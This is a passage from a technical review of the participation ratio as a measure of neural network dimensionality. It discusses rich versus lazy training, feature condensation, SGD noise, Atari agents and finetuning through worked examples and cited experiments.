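Even with unlimited, noise-free data, the participation ratio describes the cloud of activity only as a whole. Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2022) proposed a version for smaller regions in *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*. They draw a ball of radius r around a data point, compute the participation ratio of the points inside it, and average the result over many such balls. Repeating this for different radii shows how the dimension changes with scale.

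For points scattered around a flat spiral, the participation ratio depends on the size of the ball in which it is measured. In a very small ball, the scatter looks the same in all directions and the ratio is 2. In a larger ball, the scatter is narrow compared with the length of the spiral inside it, so the points look like a line and the ratio drops to about 1. When the ball contains the whole spiral, the ratio returns to 2. The ordinary participation ratio, which uses all the points at once, gives only this last value.

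The difference can be much larger. Recanatesi and colleagues also studied bell-shaped clouds of points in which the variance along the k-th direction is proportional to 1/k⁴. The ordinary participation ratio is at most about 1.17, however many directions there are, because the first direction holds most of the variance. Within a small enough ball, the points spread about equally in every direction, so the ratio for those points is close to the number of directions.

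Small balls contain few points, so the small-sample problem returns. Chun and colleagues applied their correction inside each ball and tested it on noisy artificial data from a curved surface of known dimension. As the ball shrank, the corrected estimate approached the true dimension, while the uncorrected one remained too low. A standard estimator of intrinsic dimension, which uses distances between nearest neighbours, gave much too high a value because of the noise.

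### Comparing two networks fairly

Researchers comparing two networks should give both the same inputs. Suppose a researcher measures a network with a true ratio of 100 using 1,000 inputs, and a network with a true ratio of 500 using only 100 inputs. The estimates are about 91 and 83, so the network with the lower true ratio gets the higher estimate. If the samples differ in size, the researcher can randomly discard inputs from the larger one or use the corrected estimator.

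When the samples are the same size, the uncorrected estimates usually rank the networks correctly but understate the difference between them. Vera repeated the analysis with 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions and found that the main patterns stayed the same. This is evidence for the direction of the differences between conditions, but not for their size, because all of these samples are small enough to make large participation ratios come out too low. The ranking can be wrong if the lengths of the activation vectors vary much more in one network than in the other, because the effective number of inputs then differs.

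Estimates that are compared should also use the same centring. The usual choice is to subtract each unit's mean across inputs, which measures how activity varies from one input to another. A researcher can instead subtract each input's mean across units, which is better for studying how the units' response patterns are related. The layer of 1,000 units with correlations of 0.1 scored 91 with the usual centring. If all its units have the same mean, it scores 999 with centring across units, because subtracting each input's mean removes the layer's one large component.

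Some conclusions do not depend on centring. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rephrasing a prompt makes a language model's answers more diverse. Every rephrasing they tried gave a higher participation ratio than the original prompt, both with and without centring, although the values were lower without it.

In a language model, the researcher also has to choose which tokens to include. Chun and colleagues used the last token of each sentence and found that the ratio in Llama 3 rose towards the middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) includes the marker that opens a text and reports that a related measure, based on entropy, instead drops sharply in the middle layers of six models. The main cause is the opening marker, whose activations become extremely large there. If one vector among a hundred is a hundred times as long as the others, it accounts for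 about 99% of the variance, and the participation ratio is close to 1 however varied the other 99 are.

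## Why is a low value read as a sign that few features are in use?

Some researchers, such as Ratzon and Barak, take a low participation ratio to mean only that a representation is concentrated in fewer directions. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, go further and treat low dimensionality as evidence that a network relies on few features. They argue that a network that uses few features should have activity that varies in few directions, and that some kinds of training should favour such networks. Those kinds of training should therefore lower the ratio.

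### From k features to a ratio of k

Suppose a layer carries k features of the input, and each feature moves the activation vector along its own direction. If the features are uncorrelated across inputs and produce equal variance, and their directions are perpendicular, then the k directions are principal components with equal eigenvalues. All other eigenvalues are zero, so the participation ratio is exactly k.

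The number of units makes no difference. If 1,200 units form six groups of 200, and all the units in a group respond identically to one feature, then each group varies along a single direction and the ratio is 6. It would also be 6 with two units per group. Mazzucato and colleagues derived a ceiling of Q/ρ² for Q clusters of neurons with a correlation of ρ within each cluster. In this example ρ is 1, so the ceiling is Q.

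The sizes of the groups affect the ratio, because a larger group produces more variance. If one feature has 450 units and the other five have 150 each, the ratio falls to 4.57, although the layer carries the same six features.

### Why small initial weights favour few features

The second premise comes mainly from a model that is simple enough to solve exactly. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied *diagonal linear networks*, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

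$$f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2$$

Each input has two hidden units, one that adds to the output and one that subtracts from it. The weights are squared because each hidden unit's input and output weights are equal. All weights start at the same value α, so the two units' contributions cancel and every coefficient β starts at zero. A feature in this model is one of the inputs, and the network uses it if its coefficient is not zero.

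When there are fewer training examples than inputs, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the starting value α determines which set gradient descent, the standard training method, finds. Training approaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients as α shrinks towards zero, and the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients as α grows.

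Each coefficient changes at a rate proportional to w₊² + w₋² times the correlation between its input and the remaining error. If the weights start large, they hardly change in relative terms, so w₊² + w₋² is about the same for every input and the network behaves like ordinary linear regression. If they start small, this factor is tiny at first and increases as the coefficient grows, so coefficients that grow early then grow even faster. The coefficients of the most useful inputs therefore remove the error before the others have grown noticeably.

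A network with two inputs and a single training example shows the effect. The inputs are 2 and 1 and the correct output is 2, so any coefficients with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fit perfectly. The theorem of Woodworth and colleagues implies that βᵢ = 2α² sinh(c xᵢ), where c is the value that makes the network fit the example. The function sinh is nearly linear for small arguments and grows exponentially for large ones. The last column gives the participation ratio of the hidden layer when the two test inputs vary independently with equal variance.

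| Starting weight α | β₁ | β₂ | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.005 | 0.990 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 | 1.048 | 0.915 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 | 1.197 | 0.800 | 2.00 |

With small starting weights the network relies almost entirely on the first input, and with large ones it uses both. The two sums lead to such different solutions because they respond differently when weight moves from one input to the other. If β₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, β₂ must rise from 0 to 0.2, because its input is only half as large. This raises the sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.1 but lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.85, since the square of 0.2 is only 0.04. Minimizing the sum of squares therefore spreads weight over many inputs, while minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to set the coefficients of weak or redundant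 inputs to zero.

This model also connects the two premises. When α is small, one path in each pair stays close to zero, and the variance of the other path's hidden unit is |βᵢ| times the variance of its input. For independent inputs with equal variance, the participation ratio of the hidden layer is therefore

$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{\left(\sum_i |\beta_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i \beta_i^2}$$

Suppose only five of 1,000 inputs matter, all equally. A network that finds those five from small initial weights has a ratio of 5. If it starts from very large weights, its ratio stays near 1,000 because the hidden weights barely move. The small start also helps the network learn from fewer examples. Woodworth and colleagues show that when r of d inputs matter, the number of examples needed is proportional to r log d for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, but to d for the solution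 with the smallest sum of squared weights. In this example, r log d is about 35 and d is 1,000.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, explain why features appear one at a time. They analysed networks with more layers and vanishingly small initial weights. The time a coefficient takes to reach a noticeable size equals a distance divided by a speed. The distance depends on the initial weights along the coefficient's path, and the speed depends on how strongly its input correlates with the error. After the first coefficient has grown, the network quickly adjusts it to fit the data as well as possible, and the next one appears only after another long wait. Training stops when the network fits the data, so the slower features never appear. The final solution has the smallest *weighted* sum of absolute coefficients, in which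 coefficients with shorter distances count less. The features the network ends up with therefore depend partly on its random initial weights.

Real networks may be far from this extreme. Woodworth and colleagues found that a two-layer diagonal network can need exponentially small initial weights to come close to the smallest absolute sum, although the requirement is much milder with three or more layers. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, the usual initial weights were at the edge of the lazy regime. The effect of initial weights also depends on the task. *Kernel and Rich Regimes* is about predicting numbers. For classification, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that training leads to the rich solution from initial weights of any size if it continues indefinitely.

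### When many units become one feature

A diagonal network can only reweight its inputs, whereas most networks also have to construct features. In a layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), two units whose input weights point in the same direction have proportional outputs, so one unit could replace both. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes how small initial weights cause units to gather into a few groups, each sharing a direction. While all the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero, and the weights of every unit in the layer change according to the same equation. If that equation has only a few stable directions, many units end up sharing one.

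In one example from Xu, Zhang and Zhou, a network with 100 hidden units learns a curve made of four ReLU pieces. The units first gather around a few directions, and the number of directions increases as the fit improves. They call this grouping a tendency that training settings can strengthen or weaken. In the image classifier ResNet-18, they found it in the last convolutional layer, but much less clearly in the first.

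*Weight decay*, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero, can also make units form groups, even when the initial weights are large. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it to train a network of 200 units with large initial weights on four points from a curve with two ReLU pieces. After about 450 passes through the data, the network fitted the points but looked like a typical lazy network, with units that faced in many different directions. By 80,000 passes, the active units had formed tight groups and the network closely matched the curve.

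Rich training also does not always leave few units active. In *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) trained networks of 100 hidden units to imitate a network with three. They compared ordinary gradient descent with two variants that measure the size of a weight change differently. The weights moved far from their starting values with all three methods, but one variant left only a few units active and the other left many. Those many units had still learned the directions of the three original units, and units that share a direction together add only one dimension to the participation ratio. The result is therefore a stronger reason to avoid counting active units than to avoid using the ratio.

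### A check with known features

We can test the argument if we know how many features a task requires. In a *teacher–student experiment*, a small network (the teacher) produces the correct outputs, and a larger network (the student) trains on them. Lippl and Lindsey used a teacher with six ReLU units and students with 1,000. The inputs were random points on a sphere in 15 dimensions. Some students started with small weights, which put them in the rich regime, and others with large weights, which put them in the lazy regime.

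Lippl and Lindsey counted the features that a student had learned by grouping its units with *k-means clustering*, which places K centres so that the units' input weights are as close as possible to their nearest centre. They first scaled each unit's input weights to length 1, so that only the direction mattered. They also weighted each unit by the size of its input weights times its output weight, so that units with little effect on the output had little effect on the count. The *inertia* is the share of the variance that the centres do not explain. If it is close to zero for some K, the student effectively uses at most K features. For example, if the units form six equally important groups in perpendicular directions, the inertia falls from 1 with one centre to 0.2 with five and 0 with six.

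The rich students had about six clusters, and the lazy ones showed no bias towards a small number. The rich students' clusters also pointed in nearly the same directions as the teacher's six units, and the match was closer when the student had more training examples. This matters because a student could have six clusters unrelated to the teacher's units.

Lippl and Lindsey repeated the count with a teacher of 1,000 units. With few examples, the rich students formed far fewer clusters than the teacher had units. With more examples, they formed more clusters and eventually matched the teacher very well. Rich training therefore favours few features, but a network can still learn many when it needs them to fit the data.

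For the six-unit teacher, the measured participation ratio was lower in the rich students than in the lazy ones, as the argument predicts. The lazy students' ratio should still have been far below 1,000. A very wide layer of ReLU units with random weights has a ratio of only about 27 for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 15 dimensions, because 15 directions hold about three quarters of the variance. Lazy students stay close to such a random layer, so their higher ratio mostly reflects the inputs and the random weights rather than the number of features they learned to use.

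Lippl and Lindsey found that a smaller absolute sum does not always mean fewer features. In their diagonal networks, the absolute sum mostly rose with the number of training examples, but the sparsity of the solutions went up and down. They explain that training minimizes the absolute sum, which is "only a proxy" for sparsity. They suspect that something similar happened in the ReLU students of the six-unit teacher, which were less sparse with an intermediate number of examples than with few or many.

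The solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients can use more features than another solution. Suppose the correct output is 1 for each of two training examples. Input A is 1/3 in both examples, input B is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and input C is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A network could use A alone with a coefficient of 3, or B and C with a coefficient of 1 each. The second solution uses more features, but its absolute coefficients sum to 2 instead of 3, so training from very small weights leads to it.

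### What the argument assumes

Lippl and Lindsey turned to the participation ratio because their clustering method doesn't carry over to deep networks, whose possible features are hard to list. They then used it to study finetuning, in which a trained network learns a second task. In a deep network, though, nobody can check directly whether the conditions of the argument hold:

- The activity varies only because of features that the network uses.
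- Each feature moves the activation vector along one fixed direction.
- The directions of different features are perpendicular.
- The features are uncorrelated over the inputs in the sample.
- The features produce about the same amount of variance.
- The training method favours solutions with few features, and not merely solutions with a small absolute sum.

The fourth condition often fails, because features of real objects tend to occur together. A classifier might recognise cats by six features such as fur, whiskers and pointed ears. If these have equal variance and perpendicular directions, but every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the formula for equally correlated units applies to the features as well, and the participation ratio is

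$$\frac{6}{1 + 5 \times 0.5^2} = \frac{6}{2.25} \approx 2.67$$

With sixty such features, the ratio would be 3.81, just below the ceiling of 4, so it would barely distinguish six features from sixty. Uncorrelated features with overlapping directions have the same effect. If the cosine of the angle between every pair of directions is 0.5, six features again give a ratio of 2.67.

### Why the converse does not follow

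The argument is supposed to show that few features tend to produce a low ratio. Inferring from a low ratio that a network uses few features requires the converse, that a low ratio tends to come from few features. The converse may be false even if the original claim is true.

If the first two conditions hold, the participation ratio gives a lower limit on the number of features in use. The activity of k features spans at most k dimensions, whether or not the features are correlated or have equal variance, so the ratio is at most k. A ratio of 5 therefore means that the network uses at least five features, but it sets no upper limit on their number.

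A low ratio may still be evidence that a network uses few features, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often networks that use many features also have a low ratio. Suppose half of all networks use few features, and 90% of those have a low ratio. If 10% of the networks that use many features also have a low ratio, a network with a low ratio has a 90% chance of using few features. If 60% of the networks that use many features have a low ratio, the chance is only 60%.

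To estimate that second percentage, we would need to measure the ratio in networks known to use many features. Rich students that have learned from the 1,000-unit teacher would be good candidates, but Lippl and Lindsey report single-task participation ratios only for the six-unit teacher. If the larger teacher's units point in random directions, a student layer that copied all 1,000 would have a ratio of only about 27, the same as an untrained layer.

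## How does the participation ratio differ between ways of training?

Rich students of the six-unit teacher had a lower participation ratio than lazy ones, as expected if using fewer features lowers the ratio. Other researchers have varied the initial weights, the optimizer settings, the task, and which layers are trained. They rarely know how many features their networks use, so their experiments show how training changes the ratio more clearly than why.

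### Rich and lazy training on a torus

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, chose a task for which we know the relevant inputs. The network receives four numbers, the sine and cosine of each of two angles. Since each angle runs round a circle, the inputs form a torus (the surface of a doughnut). The network has to compute an *exclusive or* (XOR), where the correct output is 1 if exactly one of the angles lies between 0° and 180°. An angle lies in that range exactly when its sine is positive, so the network needs only the two sines.

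The networks had 100 hidden units and started from either small weights (rich) or large ones (lazy). Over ten random initializations of each kind, the hidden layer's participation ratio ended lower in the rich networks. The difference comes from the input weights. The rich networks had nearly dropped the irrelevant inputs, while the lazy ones still projected all four inputs in random directions. If the hidden layer were linear, the ratio would be about 2 for the rich networks and 4 for the lazy ones, because the four inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The hidden units actually apply an S-shaped function, which can spread the activity over more directions.

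Brandon and colleagues also left a patch of the torus out of the training data, and only the rich networks gave correct answers there. The sines of 30° and 150° are equal, so a network that ignores cosines responds the same way to both angles. Once it learns the right answer for one, it also gives the right answer for the other. A lazy network tells the two angles apart and has to learn each separately. A second task, in which the output is 1 only if both answers are yes, gave similar results.

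In this experiment, networks with a low ratio relied on fewer properties of the input. It is less clear that the lazy networks *used* more features. Their extra dimensions came from the initial random mixture, as with the lazy students of the six-unit teacher, and here that mixture included the unneeded cosines.

### What a single count misses

In a classifier, the total ratio mixes two kinds of variation: differences between classes and differences among inputs of the same class. Suppose ten classes have equally spaced centres, which vary along nine directions with a total variance of 1. Within each class, the activity varies equally along 100 other directions with a total variance of 3. The participation ratio is

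$$\frac{(1+3)^2}{1^2/9 + 3^2/100} \approx 80$$

If the variance within classes shrinks from 3 to 1, the ratio falls to 33, even though every class still varies in 100 directions. The ratio also falls to 33 if the variance within classes stays at 3 but is spread over only 24 directions.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, separate these changes by treating the activations for each class as a cloud and measuring its radius R (its spread relative to the distance of its centre from the origin) and its dimension D. D depends on the points in each cloud that matter most when a flat boundary separates the classes, and is not a participation ratio. Chou and colleagues also measure how strongly the centres of different classes, and the directions in which the classes spread, line up with each other.

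These measures help to explain a layer's *capacity*, which is roughly the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions needed to separate them. Classes that remain separable after projection into a small space have high capacity. An approximate formula is

$$\text{capacity} \approx \frac{1 + R^{-2}}{D}$$

Classes with radius 0.5 and dimension 50 therefore have the same capacity, 0.1, as classes with radius 1 and dimension 20. A lower dimension does not increase capacity if the radius has grown enough to offset it.

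Chou and colleagues found this trade-off in two-layer networks that learned to classify random clouds of points. They used a scale factor to move gradually from lazy to rich training. At first, richer training reduced both the radius and the dimension. In the richest networks, the dimension fell further but the radius grew, so measuring only the dimension would miss the reversal in the radius.

Networks with similar capacity can also differ in dimension. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 300 units on neuroscience tasks, varying the rank of the initial connection matrix. All the networks reached about the same capacity, but those that started with low rank ended with a larger radius and a smaller dimension than those that started with high rank.

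### From the first layer to the last

The ratio also varies between the layers of one network. Farrell (2020), in *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods*, trained networks with ten hidden layers to classify points from 60 clusters, each randomly assigned to one of two classes. In one version, the clusters were spread over as many dimensions as a layer had units, and a flat boundary could already separate the two classes in the input. The networks still compressed the data, and the participation ratio fell from layer to layer until it was very low in the last one.

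In the other version, the clusters lay in a plane, and no straight line could separate the classes. The ratio rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, although the height and position of the peak depended on the training settings. Extra dimensions help because they can make such classes separable. For example, no line separates the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0), but a plane does once a layer adds the product of the two coordinates as a third coordinate. Once the classes are separable, a network can discard the differences within each class.

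Farrell found the same rise and fall in VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on three sets of photographs. Before training, the ratio was fairly similar across layers. After five passes through the data, it had a pronounced peak in the earlier layers and low values near the output. Training may raise the ratio in one part of a network and lower it in another, so a comparison of two ways of training can depend on the layer.

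*Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) had already found this pattern in two image classifiers with a different measure, the intrinsic dimension of each class. The estimates were around ten, in layers with up to thousands of units. Most of the compression came from the weight matrices, while the ReLU steps tended to raise the dimension slightly. Because curvature doesn't affect this measure and each class was measured separately, the fall in the later layers cannot come only from classes moving apart.

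Both works also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Neither found a significantly higher dimension for CIFAR-100. Farrell thought this was perhaps surprising, because telling more classes apart would seem to require more features. Either the networks needed few additional features to distinguish a hundred classes, or neither measure detected them.

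### Noise from small batches

Recanatesi and colleagues proposed that noise in training causes the compression. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) computes each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples, so the weights fluctuate. Suppose that a network's output is w·h, where h is the vector of hidden activations and w the output weights, and that the correct output is y. If we add independent noise of variance σ² to every output weight, the average squared error becomes

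$$(y - w \cdot h)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert h \rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes all hidden activity. Activity along w also affects the first term, so training keeps it. Activity perpendicular to w adds to the penalty without affecting the output, so training shrinks it. The participation ratio falls because the remaining activity is concentrated in fewer directions. In a linear network, there are at most as many of these directions as outputs, regardless of how many properties of the input each output depends on.

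The noise in real SGD is more complicated than this, but two experiments support the idea. When Recanatesi and colleagues added noise to the weights of a seven-layer network during training, the intrinsic dimension fell more steeply across its layers. Farrell compared networks that updated their weights after each example with networks that used the whole training set for each update, which removes the sampling noise. In three of four combinations of unit type and error measure, only training on single examples produced a low participation ratio in the last hidden layer. The full-batch networks had lower training error throughout, so the compression did not come from fitting the data better.

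In the fourth combination, which used S-shaped units, the ratio fell with or without sampling noise, so the noise is not always necessary. The effect also required optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight. Plain SGD produced no significant compression in these simulations, so sampling noise is not always sufficient either.

### Large steps and the feature sparsity coefficient

Larger steps amplify the noise. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) used steps so large that the training error levelled off. When they later reduced the step size, the network fitted the data. They conjecture that during the plateau the noise shrinks whatever the network does not need to fit the data.

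They followed two quantities during training, neither of which is the participation ratio:

- The *feature sparsity coefficient* is the fraction of a layer's units that are active and distinct, averaged over the training inputs. Units whose activations have a correlation of at least 0.95 count as one. A value of 100% means that every unit is active and distinct on every input.
- The *rank of the Jacobian* comes from a table with one row per input and one column per weight. Each entry is the sensitivity of the network's output to a small change in that weight. The rank is the number of singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest.

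In small ReLU networks, both measures fell together during the plateau. One of these networks had 100 hidden units and learned a curve through 12 points, and another had ten units in each hidden layer and learned from a teacher network with two in each. For the large image classifiers, the Jacobian would have had about 50,000 rows and 20 million columns, so Andriushchenko and colleagues measured only the coefficient. Near the output, it was typically 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% after training with large ones. Test error also fell, from about 60% to 35% on CIFAR-100, but they leave open whether the sparser features caused the improvement.

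We cannot infer from these results that large steps lower the participation ratio. The coefficient mainly measures sparse activity, because it counts the active units separately for each input. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and 1,000 equally common inputs, and each input activates a different unit with equal strength. The coefficient is then 0.1%, but the participation ratio is 999. Conversely, suppose all 1,000 units are active on every input, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. That correlation is just below the cutoff for merging units, so the coefficient is 100%, but the participation ratio is only 1.2.

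### How far ahead a network predicts

The task can change the ratio even if the architecture and the optimizer stay the same. Ratzon and Barak trained networks to predict where a move would lead in an environment of S positions in a row. The network receives a position and a move of up to A steps in either direction, and it outputs the resulting position. Each position and each move has its own input unit, so the inputs contain no information about their order. A network could memorize every combination, or it could place the positions along a line and add the move to the position.

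When moves were short, the last hidden layer had a high participation ratio and its activity had no clear order. When moves could span up to half the length of the environment, the activity of deep networks collapsed onto an orderly curve and the ratio dropped. The range of moves needed for most of this drop grew in proportion to the environment's size, S, so larger environments required longer predictions.

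Ratzon and Barak explain the drop by analysing the best linear prediction of the new position from the current position and the move. For positions arranged in a ring, they derive a formula for the dimension of the part of this prediction that depends on the current position. With 100 positions, the formula gives about 32 for moves of one step and about 4 for moves of up to ten steps. Longer moves spread each prediction over more neighbouring positions, so a few broad patterns account for most of the prediction. Deep networks tend to learn solutions with few directions, and such a solution becomes more useful as the moves get longer.

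The ratio can also be low because a network represents different environments along the same directions. One network that learned two separate environments with long moves did this, so doubling the number of positions did not require a second set of dimensions.

The ratio does not always fall as the moves get longer. In *predictive coding networks*, which learn by a method meant to resemble the brain's, it was lowest when the longest move was about half of S, and rose again beyond that. Ratzon and Barak saw such an optimum in several settings but did not investigate the cause.

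### Agents that play Atari games

In *reinforcement learning*, a network (the agent) learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Atari games from screen pixels. Each agent had three vision layers followed by two layers of 64 units each. In some agents the vision layers kept their random initial weights, and in others they learned with the rest of the network.

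Six agents learned Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, with the same training recipe. Norton counted the active units (those with an average activation above 0.01) in the first 64-unit layer and computed the participation ratio from the output of the second.

| Vision layers | Active units, first layer | Participation ratio, second layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5 | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| Frozen | 7 | 11.7 | 18.4 |
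| Frozen | 11 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Trainable | 64 | 29.1 | 14.4 |
| Trainable | 64 | 11.4 | 20.6 |
| Trainable | 64 | 12.6 | 20.5 |

All 64 units were active in the trainable agents, so counting active units could not distinguish good players from poor ones, but the participation ratio could. Norton reports ratios from about 11 in expert agents to about 31 in one that got stuck. Among the frozen agents, however, the better players had higher ratios. With three agents in each group, either pattern could be a coincidence. Each agent also played its own games, so good and poor players probably saw different situations, which may explain some of the difference in their ratios.

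The first frozen agent has a participation ratio of 9.6 in its second layer, even though that layer receives signals from only five active units. This is possible because the layer is nonlinear. Its activity has an intrinsic dimension of at most five but, like the hula hoop, can extend in more directions than that.

Norton also tested whether the active units matter by *ablation*, which means setting units to zero and measuring the effect on performance. Ablating the active units of the first layer reduced every agent's score to −21, the level of random play. The frozen agents lost only 5 to 11 of their 64 units, so their failure is evidence that those units matter. The trainable agents' failure is uninformative, because all their units were active and the test removed the whole layer, which would make any network fail. Finding out which of their 64 units matter would require ablating them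 one at a time or in small groups.

In another game, Breakout, frozen agents had fewer active units than trainable agents with competitive scores (17 to 25, compared with 51) but a higher participation ratio (about 10 to 14, compared with about 3.6). The two measures would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which agents use more features.

### Does a lower ratio mean a better network?

On the torus, the networks with the lower ratio generalized better. Ratzon and Barak found something similar with a network that received an image of a handwritten digit and a number to add, and had to draw the sum. Training with larger numbers lowered the participation ratio and improved accuracy on combinations it had never seen, although results varied widely between runs. But larger numbers also gave the network a wider range of sums to learn from, which might have improved accuracy by itself.

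Farrell first trained VGG-11, without class labels, to raise the participation ratio of its layers well above the usual level. Once normal training began, the ratio dropped within one pass through the data and then climbed back to about its usual values. The network ended up no more accurate than one without this preparation. Because the increase did not last, the experiment is only weak evidence about how accurate a network with a permanently higher ratio would be.

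A participation ratio can also be too low for the task. Farrell trained 200-unit recurrent networks to classify the clusters in a plane. Each network received an input for one time step and had to classify it nine steps later. Some networks started strongly chaotic, so their activity amplified small differences between inputs, and others started at the edge of chaos. The strongly chaotic networks expanded the data into many more dimensions and classified it almost perfectly. They also solved a harder version in which only two units received the input, while the networks that started at the edge of chaos barely raised their ratio and had a median accuracy of about 75%.

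Whether compression helps may also depend on the network's next task. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear classifier to their last layer for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Richer training at first improved accuracy on both sets, but in the richest networks CIFAR-100 accuracy dropped sharply while CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed high. In VGG-11, the main changes were that the new classes had a larger radius and their spread lined up more with the centres of other classes. In ResNet-18, the dimension of the new classes rose. A network can thus learn to separate its training classes very well while losing distinctions needed to separate other classes.

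Sparse solutions can even be worse on the original task. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) compared rich and lazy training on smooth functions over a sphere. It measured sparsity by the number of distinct active units instead of the participation ratio, so its result is more about the value of using few features than about the ratio itself. Lazy training produces a smoother function because it uses a continuous range of units, while rich training uses a limited number of ReLU units, each of which adds a sharp bend.

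Petrini and colleagues calculated how quickly the error falls as the number of training examples n grows. For a very smooth function on a sphere in three dimensions, the error is proportional to n^(−2.5) with rich training and n^(−3) with lazy training. Ten times as many examples therefore reduce the error about 316-fold in the rich network and 1,000-fold in the lazy one. If the function is rough enough, the two rates are the same. Earlier work found that rich training works better when the function depends on only a few directions of the input, as in the XOR task.

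For fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, lazy training also gave lower error on standard image datasets. Petrini and colleagues attribute this to how the networks respond to small distortions. A classifier's output should hardly change when a picture of a shoe is slightly stretched, but the outputs of the rich networks changed more than those of the lazy ones.

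## What happens to the participation ratio when a pretrained network is finetuned?

Engineers rarely train a large network from scratch for each new task. They *pretrain* it on a large dataset and then *finetune* it by training it further on a smaller dataset for the task they care about. Finetuning therefore starts from weights that already encode features. The network can keep all of those features, rely on a few of them, or build new ones.

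### Selecting from inherited features

Lippl and Lindsey proposed that finetuning can lead a network to rely on a small subset of the features it learned in pretraining, which they call *nested feature selection*. In the lazy regime, a finetuned network keeps using nearly all its pretrained features. In the ordinary rich regime, it uses a few features, regardless of whether it learned them in pretraining.

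They derived the idea from the diagonal linear network, in which each feature is one input. Suppose pretraining gave an input the coefficient b. Before finetuning, the output weights restart at a small value γ. Finetuning then finds the coefficients β that fit the new data with the smallest total penalty, where each input contributes

$$P(\beta) = s\,q\!\left(\frac{2\beta}{s}\right), \qquad s = |b| + \gamma^2, \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}$$

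If β is much smaller than s, the penalty is close to β²/s, which favours spreading weight over many inputs. If β is much larger than s, the penalty grows almost in proportion to |β|, which favours using few inputs. In both cases, the penalty is smaller for an input with a large pretrained coefficient.

A single training example is enough to show the three regimes. Two inputs, with values 2 and 1, had a coefficient of 1 in pretraining. A third input, with value 2, had a coefficient of 0. The correct output is 2 and γ is 0.01. The penalty then implies these coefficients after finetuning, depending on how far we shrink the hidden weights beforehand:

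| Hidden weights multiplied by | Strong inherited input | Weak inherited input | Strong new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

With the original weights, the network uses both inherited inputs. With weights a tenth as large, it uses only the stronger of the two and still does not use the new input. With weights a thousandth as large, pretraining has almost no effect, and the network treats the old and new strong inputs alike.

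Lippl and Lindsey proved that the preference for few features and the preference for inherited ones trade off exactly. If raising β by 1% raises the penalty by p%, then raising the pretrained coefficient by 1% lowers it by (p − 1)%, for small changes. At p = 2 the network strongly prefers inherited features but has no tendency to use few of them, while at p = 1 it strongly prefers to use few features but has no preference for inherited ones. Nested selection requires both preferences, so p must lie between 1 and 2. With γ at zero, p is 1.89 when the pretrained coefficient equals β, 1.43 when it is a tenth as large and 1.23 when it is a hundredth, so intermediate values of p occur over a wide range of coefficient ratios.

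Lippl and Lindsey's experiments with diagonal networks were consistent with this. Networks pretrained on a task with 40 relevant inputs then learned a new task that used only some of them. Without rescaling, the networks needed about as many examples when the new task used a few of these inputs as when it used many. After Lippl and Lindsey scaled the weights down, tasks with fewer relevant inputs took fewer examples.

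ReLU networks behaved this way even without rescaling. Lippl and Lindsey attribute this to small rotations of the units' input weights during finetuning, which strengthen the penalty's bias towards using few features. They say they derived this explanation after seeing the result. When the new task used one of the six features from pretraining, students with unscaled weights ended up with effectively one cluster of units, but students whose weights were ten times larger did not.

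### Counting shared dimensions

A falling participation ratio alone doesn't establish nested selection, because the network might have discarded its old features and built a few new ones. In the ReLU students, the ratio fell during finetuning in both the nested and ordinary rich regimes. Only the lazy students, whose weights were scaled up tenfold, showed no fall.

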